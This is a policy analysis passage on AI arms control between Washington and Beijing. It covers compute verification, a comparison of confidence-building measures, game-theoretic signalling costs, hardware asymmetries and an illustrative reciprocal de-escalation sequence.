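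Even a complete map of data centres would not show which work is military and which is civilian. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are so similar and so closely connected that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to agree on watermarks, separate hardware or other standards that would make military systems recognisable.

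An inspector needs the owner's help to learn what the chips are doing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record traffic on a data centre's network. The owner keeps the records but gives the inspector a coded fingerprint of each, which would expose any later alteration. The inspector then examines randomly chosen records in a secure setting. If 1% of the records showed forbidden work, checking 100 would reveal it 63% of the time, and checking 300 would reveal it 95% of the time. How much remaining doubt to accept is a political choice, as War on the Rocks points out about the inspection quotas Washington and Moscow argued over in 1963. The method covers only the machines the owner has agreed to connect.

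### How do the candidate measures compare?

| Measure | What an outsider could observe | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety tests | The report, and the results of repeating the tests on any model the outsider can use | Days |
| Incident disclosure | The report, and any damage outside the developer's own systems | Hours if there is a foreign victim, perhaps never if there is none |
| Limits on releasing dangerous model weights | Any public release | Hours |
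| A stated bar on AI launching nuclear weapons | The statement, and whatever the armed forces choose to demonstrate | At once for the words, never with certainty for the systems |
| Notice of large training runs | The notice and the named site, but not the work done there | Days for a declared run, months or longer for a hidden one |
| A wait before a stronger model helps build the next | Nothing, without access to the company | Probably after the wait is over |
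| Easing of chip controls | New rules, licences and deliveries | Days for rules, weeks for deliveries |

A published safety test is easiest to check when the model is open. American engineers can download a Chinese open model and repeat its developer's tests within days, but Chinese engineers cannot do the same with American models that are closed or that export controls have removed from the market. Washington could narrow this gap by letting Chinese testers put an agreed set of questions to a released American model. It would lose little even if China offered nothing similar. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) note in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that safety and performance research are separate enough for companies to share many of their evaluations without making rivals' models stronger. For the same reason, a government planning to exploit its rival would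 lose almost nothing by taking this step. It could publish careful reports on the models it sells and say nothing about a stronger one in the laboratory.

Disclosing an incident causes a government some embarrassment, which makes disclosure slightly more informative. The other side can also check some reports against what victims know, as when an American agent entered the Australian government portal. If an accident stays inside a laboratory, there are no outside victims to confirm the report. A year without a Chinese report might mean that Chinese developers had been careful or that officials had kept accidents secret, and Beijing would face the same uncertainty if the United States reported nothing.

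A promise not to publish the weights of dangerous models is easy to monitor, because anyone can see a public release within hours. But discovering a violation would come too late to undo it, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Outsiders also wouldn't notice if a developer passed the weights privately to an army or an ally. And since the promise would restrict Chinese developers far more than American ones, Beijing would have little reason to treat American restraint as a concession. A narrower promise would be easier to match. Each government could ask its developers to withhold only models that fail a named test, such as one that measures whether a model can break into power networks.

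The nuclear pledge has an obvious counterpart, because both governments made a version of it in 2024 and either can safely keep it alone. American officers could add something observable by demonstrating how a launch order depends on codes that people hold. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the electronic locks on nuclear weapons as evidence that armed forces can credibly restrict the weapons' use. This demonstration would show that one safeguard exists, but not that every route to a launch has one.

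Notice of training runs has a precedent in Europe. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* mentions that the EU's AI Act requires developers to tell the Union's AI Office about general-purpose models above roughly 10²⁵ operations. A notice between governments would let each prepare for a stronger model, and either could stop giving notice at any time. It would also help a rival target its spying, so a sensible notice would give the month and the site but not the model's design. A false notice would be hard to expose. If Beijing reported that no Chinese developer was planning a large run, seeing the fans moving at Horinger would not disprove it.

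A waiting period, one form of the pacing that Amodei and many company employees want, would be much harder to verify. A company would wait, say, 60 days after training a new model before using it to develop the next one. The data centres would stay busy with other work, so satellite images would show no difference. An employee could report a violation, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblower programmes could work even when development is spread over small sites. But the 60 days would probably be over before an employee had discovered the violation and decided to report it, and the government had judged whether the report was true.

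Beijing has sought an easing of chip controls more openly than any other concession. It could see such a move, which would require a sacrifice that an American government bent on dominating China would be unlikely to make. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Washington could stop later deliveries but could not recover chips it had already let through.

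Renting out chips would be a more reversible way to ease controls, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer in a day. But Washington tightened controls on remote access in a November 2026 rule. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Chinese companies had been remotely using advanced chips that they could not import. The Singapore company Megaspeed is suspected of selling such access. The rule also requires licences for five more countries (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The United States could take the initiative by granting a small rental licence for a Chinese hospital or university, but this would need an exception to the new rule.

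### Can a government show that it will not exploit a lead?

A government loses little if the other side cheats on safety tests or incident reports. The stakes are higher if one side might use AI to gain lasting power over the other. Patell and Guest consider the extreme case, in which AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage and other countries fear for their survival. They ask how Washington could reassure those countries before one of them attacks to prevent that advantage.

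A government's measures can carry four kinds of cost. When a government *ties its hands*, for instance with a public promise, it incurs a cost only if it breaks its word. A government incurs a *sunk cost* immediately and *installment costs* later, whatever it does in the meantime. It incurs a *reducible cost* in advance and recovers it by behaving well.

Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 points from subjugating China, while a restrained one would gain nothing. Either would lose 10 points if China attacked today. If accepting a sunk cost could prevent the attack, the restrained government would give up at most 10 points, while the aggressive one would give up as many as 110, because it would avoid the attack and gain its 100 points later. A sunk cost above 10 points could therefore come only from the government that China has reason to fear, and installment costs have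 the same problem.

A promise can work if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. A penalty of 20 points would not stop the aggressive government, which would still gain 80 by breaking the promise, but a penalty of 100 would. Both kinds of government would then make the promise and keep it, so China could rely on it without learning anything about American intentions. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties could be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might by then be too weak to do so.

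A reducible cost does not depend on anyone's disapproval. The United States could keep a large stock of AI chips in a third country and use them remotely, on the understanding that it would forfeit them if it broke its promise. But to deter it from seeking domination, the chips would have to be worth about as much to it as domination, and a government powerful enough to dominate might seize the chips.

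Patell and Guest also describe *foreclosure guarantees*, which remove the dangerous option altogether. For example, American AI systems might refuse to help subjugate another country even if their operators ordered them to. Nobody can yet make models refuse such orders reliably. China would also have to be sure that no secret system lacked the restriction, and that a restricted system would not help build an unrestricted successor.

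Two kinds of change weaken all these signals. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. If the gain from domination rises from 100 points to 1,000 as AI improves, a penalty fixed at 100 no longer deters anyone. The second is the type shift problem, which arises because leaders are replaced and can change their minds once they have more power. Suppose China is 90% sure that the present American government is restrained, and sees a 10% chance each year that it will turn aggressive. After four years its confidence is down to 59%, below the two-thirds needed for restraint in the first trust example above.

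These obstacles are greatest if one country can achieve such dominance. James Fearon, in the RAND collection, thinks AI will not free any country from the danger of nuclear retaliation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will. If they are right, an aggressive government has less to gain by waiting, and modest signals are worth more. Patell and Guest accept that reassurance becomes easier when a rival is unsure whether dominance is possible or whether the United States wants it. Mazarr recommends that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He thinks the two governments trust each other too little for the promises to be enough by themselves, but he sees them as a base for further steps.

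### Unequal rivals

The same rule can affect the two countries very differently. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, yet Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. A 10% cut at Colossus 2 would idle about 113,000 H100-equivalents, more than everything now running at Horinger. A ceiling of 500,000 H100-equivalents per site would restrict the Americans without affecting any known Chinese data centre.

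The American lead in hardware is likely to last. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's shortage of memory chips should ease by 2028, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. The American lead in released models is only a few months, so a 60-day American wait that China did not reciprocate could use up much of it. Neither government knows how advanced the other's unreleased models are.

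Americans also find it harder to track Chinese AI work done outside China. A Chinese company can train a model in a rented data centre in another country, where satellite images would show the building but not who was renting it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses such computing power unless providers are required to identify their customers.

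Private companies control most of what Washington might offer. The president can publish a government testing framework or remove software from a command centre, but he cannot promise that OpenAI will announce its training runs unless OpenAI agrees or a law compels it. Export controls can keep a model off the market, but they do not govern how a company uses it in the laboratory. Chinese regulators already decide which AI services reach the public, but they would also need new rules to cover work inside companies.

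Shoker and colleagues suggest that companies could carry out many confidence-building measures themselves. Beijing might even treat such measures as official steps. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Beijing could likewise see an American company's broken promise as the government's.

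Rapid progress makes all of this more difficult. The earlier calculation of how patient a government must be when cheating stays hidden for k rounds assumed that the advantage disappeared on discovery. A company that used a forbidden month to build a better model would keep the model. Suppose the cheat receives 1 + x points a round after discovery, instead of 1. Restraint is then worthwhile only if

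3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + (1 + x)δᵏ, which means δᵏ ≥ 2/(4 − x).

If x is 1 and discovery takes four rounds, δ must be at least 0.90 to prevent cheating, compared with 0.84 before. Once x reaches 2, a side that cheats does as well under punishment as an honest side does under the agreement, so no amount of patience will prevent cheating.

### What would a GRIT sequence for AI look like?

If Washington tried Osgood's strategy in 2027, it would probably have to move first, since Freeman expects Beijing to prefer reacting. The sequence below is an illustration, and neither government has proposed it.

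| Step | What Washington announces | Reply it invites | Waiting time | If Beijing is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | On 1 February it will publish the testing framework it completed in August 2026, without details that would help attackers | An account of how China tests models for hacking ability, or another step of China's choice | 60 days | Take Step 2 on time |
| 2. Accidents | It will send Beijing a technical report on one accident with an American model, and publish a shorter version | A report on one Chinese accident, or a named official for the incident channel | 90 days | Take Step 3 in a weaker form, with notice only after each run has ended |
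| 3. Training runs | For a year, the six companies in the White House accord will give 30 days' notice of runs above 10²⁶ operations | Notice of comparable Chinese runs | 120 days | Keep giving notice for the year, and try another small step in a different field |
| 4. Waiting period | For 60 days, the companies will not use one new model to build its successor | The same wait for the next leading Chinese model | 60 days | End the wait on the announced date and return to small steps |

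Publishing the testing framework is a good first step because it would help American companies as well as Chinese regulators. Beijing could respond easily, and Washington would lose little if Beijing did not. The accident report carries more risk of embarrassment, so the invitation gives Beijing the easier option of naming an official. That would reveal nothing about Chinese models, but it would make the channel promised in September 2026 more useful.

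Advance notice of large training runs would probably cause the first serious trouble. The companies would have to agree, and some would object to telling a competitor when a stronger model was coming. Beijing might reply that no Chinese company planned a run of that size, and Washington would have no good way to check. It could be taking a larger risk based only on Beijing's word if it accepted the answer as reciprocation, but if it rejected the answer, an honest Chinese government would conclude that replying was pointless.

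The sequence would most likely fail at the waiting period. Washington would reach it about nine months after the first step. By then both countries would have newer models, and the 10²⁶ threshold might no longer cover the most dangerous ones. US companies could lose two months of a short lead, and Beijing could not confirm that they had waited. Chinese officials could dismiss the announcement as a trick. Even if they believed it, they would still have to persuade Chinese companies to give up a chance to catch up. Anyone in Washington who shared Bessent's view that the Chinese won't pause would oppose the step from the start.

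A fourth step would have a better chance because satellites could check it. An American company might shut down one named data-centre building for 60 days, and China might answer by shutting one at Horinger. Each side could watch for moving fans and vapour from the cooling towers. Each owner would lose computing power during the shutdown but could end it by switching the machines back on. But a company with spare capacity could move the work to another site, so a photograph of motionless fans would show that it had given up some computing power, not that its research had slowed.
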